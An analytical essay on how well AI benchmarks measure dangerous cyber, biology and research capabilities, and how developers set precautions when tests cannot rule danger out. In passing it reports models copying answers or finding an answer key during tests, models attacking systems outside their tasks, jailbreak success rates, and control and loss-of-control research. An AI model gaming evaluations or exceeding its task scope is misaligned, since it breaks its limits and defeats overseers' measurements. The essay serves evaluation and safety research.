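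Simplifications can also interact, so removing them one at a time does not show the effect of removing them together. Suppose a model succeeds in 80 percent of runs when it knows where the flaw is and nobody defends the network. Adding a defender lowers this to 60 percent, and hiding the flaw's location instead lowers it to 40 percent. If each change cut the success rate by the same proportion regardless of the other, the two together would leave 30 percent (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5). But a model that has to search for the flaw takes longer and produces more activity that the defender could notice, so the real figure might be close to zero.

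Testing every combination of five simplifications takes 32 versions of the test, or 320 runs at ten runs each. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 320 runs would cost about $54,000, not counting the cost of building the versions. Removing one simplification at a time takes six versions and about $10,000. A sensible compromise is to do that and also start from the most realistic version and restore one simplification at a time, which takes 12 versions in total and about $20,000. If a simplification changes the results much more in one set of tests than in the other, its effect depends on which other simplifications are present.

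Starting with a realistic test and then making it easier can also show what help a model would need from an attacker. Suppose a model never succeeds in the realistic version, but succeeds in 60 percent of runs once someone tells it where the flaw is. The model may not be very dangerous by itself, but an attacker who can already find flaws, or can buy that information, could supply what it lacks.

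## How can one judge whether a benchmark measures what it claims?

Most people who rely on a benchmark score cannot rebuild the test with one simplification removed, so they have to judge the benchmark as published. Its designers often give them little information for doing so. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4 percent of them came with any evidence that they measured what they claimed to, and only 16 percent reported margins of error or statistical tests when comparing models.

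Anyone who wants to use the score therefore has to gather the missing evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) recommends defining the ability in advance, checking whether different tests of it agree, comparing the scores with scores for other abilities and with an outside standard, and inspecting individual questions and runs for faults. Because somebody will act on the result of a dangerous capability test, its users should also name the decision it will inform, compare its tasks with the steps involved in causing the harm, and say what would prove them wrong.

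Suppose someone claims that a model that solves Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, can attack real organisations.

### State the claim and the decision it serves

That claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which organisations it covers, how much human help the model gets or how often the attack has to work. A testable version might be that any model that solves 90 percent of Cybench without copying solutions can also take over a small company's unmonitored network, without expert help, at least once in ten attempts.

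Which mistake is worse depends on the decision the score informs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold for a capability before deploying it. At the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards during development too. If a high Cybench score would trigger such safeguards, a misleadingly high score wastes money and delays a release, but if a low score would excuse the developer from them, a misleadingly low score exposes the public to those risks.

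People may also use a benchmark for purposes its designers did not have in mind. SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, began partly as a measure of risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key component of the company's Medium risk level for model autonomy. When OpenAI revised its risk framework, it listed long-range autonomy as a research category, for abilities that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Meanwhile, the industry had adopted the benchmark as a standard measure of progress in coding. Even when a score is good evidence that one model codes better than another, it can be poor evidence that either is dangerous when it acts by itself.

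### Map the tasks to the steps of the harm

The next step is to list what an attacker would have to do and check which parts the benchmark covers. For an attack on an organisation, the list might look like this:

| Step in the attack | Does Cybench test it? | Tests that come closer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Partly, since every challenge contains one | Irregular's test on current products |
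| Exploiting it | Yes | ExploitBench, on part of a real browser |
| Spreading through a network | No | The Last Ones and Zero Energy |
| Coping with defenders | No | Simulated networks with an AI defender |
| Turning access into damage | No | Cooling Tower, for industrial equipment |

A high score supports the claim only if we also assume that models that can do the first two steps can usually do the others. A low score doesn't rule out danger, because many attackers don't need those two steps. Intruders often get in with a stolen password or by deceiving an employee, and a model that failed every Cybench challenge might still help them. Some challenges may also have little to do with the harm, because hacking competitions commonly include puzzles, such as breaking a deliberately weak cipher, that few attacks on companies would involve.

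### Audit the questions and the scoring

Even a well-chosen task gives a misleading score if the question or the scoring is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, shows how this can happen. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and the code from before the repair, then writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies tests it never sees. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the company kept 500.

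Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the problems were responsible. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems, or 59.4 percent.

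| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the solution that a correct repair doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

In one case, the hidden tests use a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

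The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the full set. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Those problems probably accept correct work, but some may also accept incorrect work, and an audit of problems that models fail is unlikely to reveal that.

Tests that reject correct work make models look less capable than they are. If nobody could honestly solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, and a model that scored 80.9 percent would be close to that limit. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a particular setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly when the project had introduced that setting.

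To find out how common such memories were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem in the set over 15 turns. For some problems, every model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from only the problem's identification code. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so it is unclear how much memory raises scores.

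Faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is and memory makes it look more capable, but the two errors do not simply cancel out. If a test demands a name that the description leaves out, a model that works out the repair for itself will almost certainly fail, while a model that remembers the original repair can pass. The flawed problems therefore partly measure memory. The 31 flawed problems that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

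OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it checked Pro for contamination, it found far fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. This is evidence about how much models have memorized, but not about whether Pro's tests accept every correct repair. Expert review may not settle that, since three experts checked every problem in Verified and still missed tests that reject correct repairs.

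Cybench scores more simply. It checks only whether the flag is right, so a model cannot lose credit for solving a challenge in an unexpected way. Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect score suggests that few of the challenges are broken. But a model that copies a flag gets the same credit as one that solves the challenge.

### Read how the model succeeded

Reviewers have to read transcripts to tell whether a model earned a flag or copied it, and audits of Cybench have found both. A reviewer can pick successful runs at random and record whether the model exploited the intended weakness, found another way to hack the target, copied the answer or took advantage of a fault in the test. Reviewers need to check failed runs just as carefully for refusals and crashed tools.

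The sample of transcripts has to be fairly large. If a reviewer reads 30 successful transcripts and finds no shortcuts, as many as 10 percent of all successful transcripts could still contain one, because a sample of 30 would miss a share that large about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). If the reviewer reads 100 and finds none, the plausible maximum falls to about 3 percent.

Transcripts support part of the Cybench claim. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 not to search for solutions, it still solved 20 of 23 challenges without sign of cheating. The model may have remembered some published solutions from training, but the result is good evidence that it can solve competition challenges.

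### Look for agreement and divergence

If Cybench measures hacking ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other hacking tests. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Cybench scores should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If they correlate just as strongly with scores on history questions, Cybench may be measuring general skill at benchmarks.

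Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when different people made the tests and used different methods. In Costa's audit of evidence about AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from a single METR programme. Such results share tasks and scoring methods, so one mistake could affect them all, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Cybench scores agree poorly with scores on The Last Ones. In AISI's April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 16 of that test's 32 steps and never took over the undefended network. Both tests may measure hacking, but only The Last Ones requires a model to carry out a long plan.

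Researchers can study many benchmarks at once with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain the correlations between scores. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores, f is its level on each underlying ability, or factor, and e is the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark. L is a table of "loadings", which show how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. If hacking is a distinct ability, hacking tests should load heavily on a factor that history questions barely depend on.

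AI models complicate this analysis because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, on topics such as logic, counting and sarcasm. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the sets shared, and larger models tended to score higher on that factor. It largely reflects how many parameters, or adjustable values, each model has, so calling it general intelligence could be misleading.

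Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. Adding size improved the fit more than enough to justify the extra complexity. The new model also divided most of the shared variance among three factors (41, 36 and 14 percent). Kearns credits this division to including size, but a version with the curve and without size produced almost the same one (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the curve may have broken up the dominant factor.

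He also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict new results. He hid one set of puzzles at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and predicted the top fifth of the scores on the hidden set. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one set of puzzles accounted for about 70 percent of it. None of the puzzles tested a dangerous ability, so the method is still unproven on AI risk evaluations.

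### Why correlation with general capability settles little

A hacking test that correlates strongly with general capability may still measure hacking skill, because hacking may consist mostly of reasoning and programming, which are also part of general capability. However, the correlation does not show that the test is a good guide to real attacks.

Suppose the test correlates at 0.9 with an index of general capability, and the ability to attack real networks also correlates at 0.9 with that index. The correlation between the test and the real ability could then be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. If the two correlations with the index are r and s, the limits are

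rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

At the upper limit, test scores predict real ability perfectly. At the lower limit, test scores and real ability rise together only because both rise with general capability. Among models with the same general capability, those with higher test scores would be worse at real attacks. Evaluators often need to compare models of similar general capability, such as two released in the same month, and they cannot tell from the overall correlation which is more dangerous.

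Comparing models that differ mainly in one ability provides better evidence. When researchers filtered documents on hazardous biology out of a model's training data, the model scored about 13 points lower on WMDP than an otherwise similar one. If the two models do equally well on general tests, the gap suggests that WMDP measures some of that knowledge. For Cybench, researchers could give one copy of a model extra training in hacking and leave another unchanged. If the training raised the Cybench score but did not help the model attack simulated networks, the benchmark would be a poor guide to how well a model can carry out attacks.

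### When two statistical checks disagree

Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, measure something that eight other benchmarks do not. Zhu applied two checks to the same scores and got opposite answers. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one effort setting, so some models appear more than once.

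The structural check tests whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variance than 95 percent of comparable factors in random data. With each benchmark contributing one unit of variance, for a total of 12, the first factor accounted for 9.53 units. The second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 required. Newer models tend to score higher on everything, so Zhu also removed the part of each score that followed the model's release date. Even then, only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks failed the check.

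For the predictive check, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once using their simple average and once using three factors. The factors predicted better, which suggests that the average leaves out useful information. They raised the share of variance explained from 77 to 81 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the reduction in error excluded zero.

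The gain came from linear methods, which fitted the data best. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The twelve benchmarks therefore seem to contain information that a single average misses, but that information is not specific to the economic benchmarks.

The predictive check can pick up a small improvement that the structural check would miss, because the structural check can detect only a large block of shared variance. Small differences may matter for risk, since a rare skill such as finding unknown software flaws might hardly affect an average of twelve benchmarks. Zhu recommends that designers run both checks and say which one their benchmark passed.

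But the predictive check works only if the other benchmarks reflect the ability in question, and many tests of dangerous capability have few similar benchmarks to compare them with. Both checks also require scores that vary. On a saturated benchmark such as Cybench, the leading models get nearly the same score, so their results provide little evidence of how the benchmark relates to anything else.

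### Compare the scores with an outside outcome

Both of Zhu's checks compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks. Checking Cybench against real outcomes would mean testing whether models with higher scores succeed more often against the same real organisations than models with lower scores. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that some AI agents can attack a real company, but a single break-in doesn't provide that comparison.

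Companies that consent to trial attacks could provide evidence of whether Cybench scores predict success against real systems. Many already hire people to test their security this way, and evaluators could give the same assignment to models with a range of Cybench scores. The number of models would limit what evaluators could learn. If the correlation between score and success across ten models were 0.8, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. That interval would be too narrow if several models came from the same developer and shared much of their training.

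An example from biology shows why such a check is worthwhile. Models had beaten experts on benchmark questions about assembling DNA, but in the laboratory trial, DNA assembly was the only task on which novices with models succeeded less often than novices without them.

### State what would overturn the claim

People who make a claim should say beforehand which result would make them give it up. Defenders of the testable version of the Cybench claim should give it up if a model solves 90 percent of the challenges without cheating but fails ten times in a row to take over a small, undefended network. Claude Opus 4.6 may already be such a model. A defender could reply that AISI's token limit held it back on The Last Ones, or that copied flags had inflated its Cybench score. Evaluators can test both replies by raising the limit and checking the transcripts.

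On present evidence, a carefully checked Cybench score shows skill at competition challenges. It is weaker evidence that a model can exploit real software. Claude Opus 4.8 solved nearly all the challenges researchers gave it, but built working exploits for only 2 of 18 recent Firefox flaws. The score is even weaker evidence that a model can take over a whole network, as the results of Opus 4.6 suggest, and it provides no evidence about how models fare against defenders who respond. Newer models have taken over better-protected simulated networks, so AI may well be able to attack some real organisations, but the evidence for that comes mainly from those other tests.

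Developers have seldom said what evidence would overturn their conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results that would require this. Its checklist covers the threat, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison such as expert scores, and the interpretation. Under the standard, developers should state which results would rule a capability in or out. They should also state what evidence would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance. If some details are too sensitive to publish, developers can show them to an independent body and include its statement in the report.

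*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against this standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met for at least one test, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would disprove the conclusions. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any single test, including those it met only partly.

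These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, though developers may have improved since. All three researchers had helped write the standard, so they were not neutral about its importance, but they invited the companies to dispute the assessments.

Reed and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. OpenAI reported the same Virology Capabilities Test score, 59 percent, for o3 and the older o1, using a format in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio ran the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had named its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, but readers of the original report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

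McCaslin and colleagues point out that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could meet every criterion with a poor benchmark, though the reporting would give outsiders a better chance of noticing.

### What a review of a whole field found

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied checks like these to research on loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They made 25 assessments in all because some studies covered more than one property.

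Three of the researchers independently rated each assessment on whether the study measured the intended property (construct validity), covered all of it (content validity) and produced findings that would carry over to real use (external validity). They settled disagreements by majority vote. A count of their ratings gives:

| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
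| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

A finding with even one "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. A property with mostly "cautious" ratings counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what the study had found, and one with mostly "reasonable" ratings counted as highly plausible or highly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probability estimates.

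After combining the studies, Uuk and colleagues judged six of the eight properties weakly plausible, autonomous replication speculative, and situational awareness (a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances) weakly implausible. One reason for the last judgment was that scores on a test of situational awareness correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so the awareness test might not measure awareness specifically. That doubt is fair, but the correlation alone isn't enough to settle what the test measures.

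The rules for combining studies can also hide useful information. The replication verdict rests on RepliBench and a study that reached the opposite conclusion. The reviewers acknowledge that the two tested different things, so both could be right, but the rules treat them as conflicting evidence. The verdict on situational awareness also depends on the raters' judgement, since stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

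That verdict is also dated, because Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and the models in those studies are from mid-2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 has since worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and found the answer key, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models lack situational awareness. On the other hand, the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, yet no property reached "highly plausible".

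Better experiments could improve some of these ratings, but perhaps not the external validity ratings for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model would escape its developer's control would have to give it a real chance to escape. Uuk and colleagues therefore caution that evidence may be weak because researchers can't responsibly run stronger tests, rather than because the model lacks a dangerous ability.

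## What should be decided when the tests can no longer rule danger out?

A developer has to decide what to do with a model even if nobody can responsibly run the test that would settle how dangerous it is. Suppose a new model has passed every quick biology test there is. A harder test might distinguish a dangerous model from one that just knows a lot of biology, but nobody has built it. An assessor can't call the model safe, because the case for safety relied on models failing these tests, and can't call it dangerous either, because most harmless models would have passed too.

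While waiting for better evidence, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model or hold it back. Even without that evidence, the assessor can ask how likely danger must be to justify a particular precaution.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The answer depends on two costs. C is the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and L is the loss from leaving it out when the model really is dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, taking the precaution wastes (1 − p)C on average, and leaving it out loses pL. The precaution is the better choice if pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

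p > C / (C + L)

If missing a danger would be 50 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, perhaps because the precaution is to abandon the model altogether, the threshold is 50 percent. The table applies both thresholds to the earlier invented example comparing easy and hard tests, in which 10 percent of new models are dangerous.

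| What the assessor knows | Probability of danger | Cheap safeguards (threshold 2%) | Very costly measure (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model failed the easy test | 0.6% | No | No |
| The model failed the hard test | 3.4% | Yes | No |
| No test results | 10% | Yes | No |
| The model passed the easy test | 12% | Yes | No |
| The model passed the hard test | 61% | Yes | Yes |

The cheap safeguards are justified before anyone runs a test, and they stay justified unless the model fails the easy test. The very costly measure is justified only if the model passes the hard test. So if a model has passed the easy test and no hard test is available, being unable to rule out danger is enough reason to adopt the safeguards but not the costly measure.

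The same numbers show when the missing hard test would be worth building. Of the 819 models in 1,000 that pass the easy test, suppose 115 also pass the hard one and 704 fail it. Among those 704 are 29 dangerous models, or about 4 percent. That is still above the 2 percent threshold for adding cheap safeguards, so the developer has no reason to wait for the hard test before adding them. The decision on the very costly measure, however, would depend on the hard test's result.

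Real assessors have no such percentages, and a pass on an easy test hardly changes what they believed before. Someone who started at 2 percent would move to about 2.5 percent and should still add the cheap safeguards, while someone who started at 1 percent would move to about 1.2 percent and should not. The two could agree about the test and both costs and still reach opposite decisions.

L also depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose the harm would be 51 times as great as the burden of the safeguards. If they prevent all of it, leaving them out causes a net loss of 50, as above. If they prevent only half, the net loss is 24.5, and the threshold rises to 3.9 percent. A model's failure on the hard test would then be enough to justify dropping the safeguards.

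### What developers decided

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 fits a low threshold for requiring safeguards. The company's policy required stronger safeguards both for a model that had reached a capability threshold and for one that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. Uncertainty was therefore enough to require safeguards, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 measures to Opus 4 as a precaution.

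Those safeguards imposed a fairly small burden. Filters blocked a narrow class of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They required a moderate amount of extra computing and mistakenly blocked some legitimate requests. More than 100 security controls protected the model's files from theft. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. It had also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But a precaution like this is harder to drop than to adopt, because dropping it requires evidence that the model is below the threshold, and that evidence was missing when the precaution was adopted.

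In February 2026 OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability without definitive evidence that it had reached that level (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills. It used one test for each skill: professional capture-the-flag tasks for finding advanced exploits, simulated networks for carrying an attack through from start to finish, and CVE-Bench for working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI called passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because the capture-the-flag tasks follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications,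 and nobody defends the simulated networks.

OpenAI could argue that a model was not High only while it failed at least one of the three tests. That argument depended on the claim, drawn from past incidents, that a severe attack needs all three skills. But a model that can cheaply make thousands of attempts might do severe harm without being consistent.

A fixed pass mark can also separate models that are nearly equal. OpenAI withheld a High rating from the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it was not consistent enough. Yet the two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag tasks and scored 87 and 90 percent on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency. CVE-Bench had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance.

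OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had other recent models. Every model it compared scored below the median expert's 42 percent on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, so OpenAI evidently did not think that failing this test ruled High out. When it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide the model's capabilities.

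The precautions for GPT-6 Astra were more disruptive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned users that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

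Twenty-five days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It could settle the question quickly because it had a hard test with a clear result. Experts had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and an exploit either works or it doesn't. Nobody can run the equivalent test in biology, and Anthropic's evidence stayed ambiguous.

### Judgement in place of tests

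When automated tests stop ruling danger out, developers turn to people's opinions, comparisons with earlier models and tests of the safeguards themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a well-documented example. Anthropic reported that the model had saturated all of its cyber tests and most of its automated tests of AI research. For AI research, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The table shows four of the tests.

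| Test | Level Anthropic had set | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300 times faster, about 40 hours of expert work | 427 times with experimental tools, 190 times with standard ones |
| A set of small research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |
| Long bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

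The last result is odd because Anthropic intended the bug-fixing tasks to be an earlier checkpoint, easier than the research tests. OpenAI's audit found faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, which may explain the result, so a score just under the threshold is not very reassuring.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of work on tools and prompts could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that the model was below the threshold,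 but said the case for this was weaker than for any earlier model and called the situation a "gray zone".

Asking people who use a model every day is sensible, since they see it fail at things no benchmark includes. Respondents said that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans and to manage week-long tasks. But the survey measured their opinions poorly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 percent. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. So even if every respondent had chosen "unlikely", the result could support a decision that required the probability to be below about 50 percent, but not one that required it to be below 2 percent.

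METR also objected that staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that the company would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and that one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any changed answers could only make the model look safer. One of the five never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. METR's own trials had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It added that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

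METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but largely for reasons outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests, and people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Those months of use are good evidence, but they were available only because Anthropic had already released the model. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent". Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

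Anthropic also took a precaution that made the survey matter less. A model over the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised to prepare such a report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. Since the extra work was roughly that of writing a report, even a small probability of being over the threshold justified the precaution.

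In Anthropic's biology trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to experts than its predecessor, and the resulting protocols still contained critical errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic judged the model to be below the company's next biological threshold, but with less confidence than it wanted, partly because restricted information limited what it knew about likely attackers. More expert opinion about the model would not provide that knowledge.

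Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes less work. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. This is useful only if the assessment of the stronger model was sound, because the newer assessment repeats any error in it. Comparing average performance can also miss a specific skill at which the weaker model is better.

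Developers can also show that their safeguards would stop a model from causing harm, instead of arguing that the model is incapable of it. The outlet Transformer describes "control" tests, in which people assume that the model is trying to defeat its restrictions and look for ways it could succeed. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. Control tests have improved since, but they raise the same questions of validity as capability tests.

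In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into harmful hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), although OpenAI has other filters and can ban users. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But Astra's clean result did not carry over to AISI's simulation, which used different tasks and in which Astra attacked outside projects in 12 percent of runs.

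### How much evidence should a costly measure need?

The case for precaution rests on timing as well as on the size of the harm. A developer that waits for proof may get it only from an attack, or from a trial that ends after stronger models have been released. Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 measures in advance, which is partly why it could apply them to Opus 4 when it only suspected they were needed.

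People who ask for stronger evidence are often thinking of more expensive measures, and they have a point about those. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), reports what companies ask when they write safety policies. Many ask whether a test shows any added risk compared with a search engine, which was also Peppin and colleagues' complaint. Some ask whether they can afford the security the policy would require. One person told Painter that a start-up of about 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

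A single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, however much it spends. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the highest level of security for a model's files, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Measures like that require governments or the whole industry to act. Anthropic found that its uncertain evidence of danger was enough for it to restrict itself but too weak to persuade others.

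A costly measure also achieves less if competitors do not adopt it. Suppose again that the harm would cost 51 times as much as the measure, but that one company acting alone prevents only a tenth of it, because attackers can use another company's model. The threshold for acting rises from 2 to about 20 percent, so the 12 percent chance of danger that remains after a pass on the easy test no longer justifies the measure. If the whole industry acted and prevented all the harm at the same relative cost, the threshold would fall back to 2 percent. This is a good argument for collective action, but each company can also use it as an excuse for not acting alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

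One way out of the dispute is to agree in advance which test results would trigger which measures. Righetti's decisive trial and the "if-then" commitments that Painter helps companies write are both proposals of this kind. Painter argues that such commitments let people avoid arguing about how fast AI will progress. Sceptics have no reason to object, because the policy requires nothing if dangerous capabilities never appear. He also says that companies with such policies hire more people for security, because their managers can see that a lack of safeguards could delay a new model.

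That bargain is fair to sceptics only if harmless models rarely trigger the measures. In the invented example, 80 percent of harmless models pass the easy test, so a commitment tied to it would burden most developers even if the sceptics were right. A commitment tied to a hard test avoids this, but someone has to build the test before models are likely to reach the threshold. Painter expected building such tests to become more difficult, and suggested that some commitments might instead depend on incident reports or on how people use the models. Incident reports, however, arrive only after something has gone wrong.

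Anthropic's experience also shows that agreeing on a threshold does not settle how to test for it. The company set its capability levels in advance, but found them far more ambiguous than expected when models came near them. Its revised policy of February 2026 separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy also replaces some commitments with nonbinding public goals and requires a published risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. A personal commentary on the change, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. It noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments.

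An advance agreement therefore needs a rule for ambiguous results as well as clear ones. Anthropic's earlier policy, for example, required safeguards for any model not shown to be well below a threshold. That rule worked while the next set of safeguards was feasible. It would have been much harder to follow at a level where one company might be unable to provide the safeguards.

### Declaring the assumptions

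Even without an agreed test, a developer can say exactly what its conclusion depends on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require this of any developer that uses evaluations to argue that a model is safe. For an existing model, they list three assumptions:

- the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones;
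- the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

They list seven more for predictions about future models, including that a warning sign will appear early enough for developers to stop. Developers would publish the list with their reasons, except where that would help attackers, and outside experts would review it.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the second assumption is that nobody can carry out a severe attack without all three of the skills OpenAI tested. OpenAI nearly stated this when it explained how it had chosen the tests. Once this is stated, an outside reviewer could look for a past attack that lacked one of the skills, or ask whether a model might succeed by a route no human attacker has used. Anthropic's survey rested on the unstated assumption that staff can judge what a model could do with better tools, and METR, which saw the questions, challenged that assumption.

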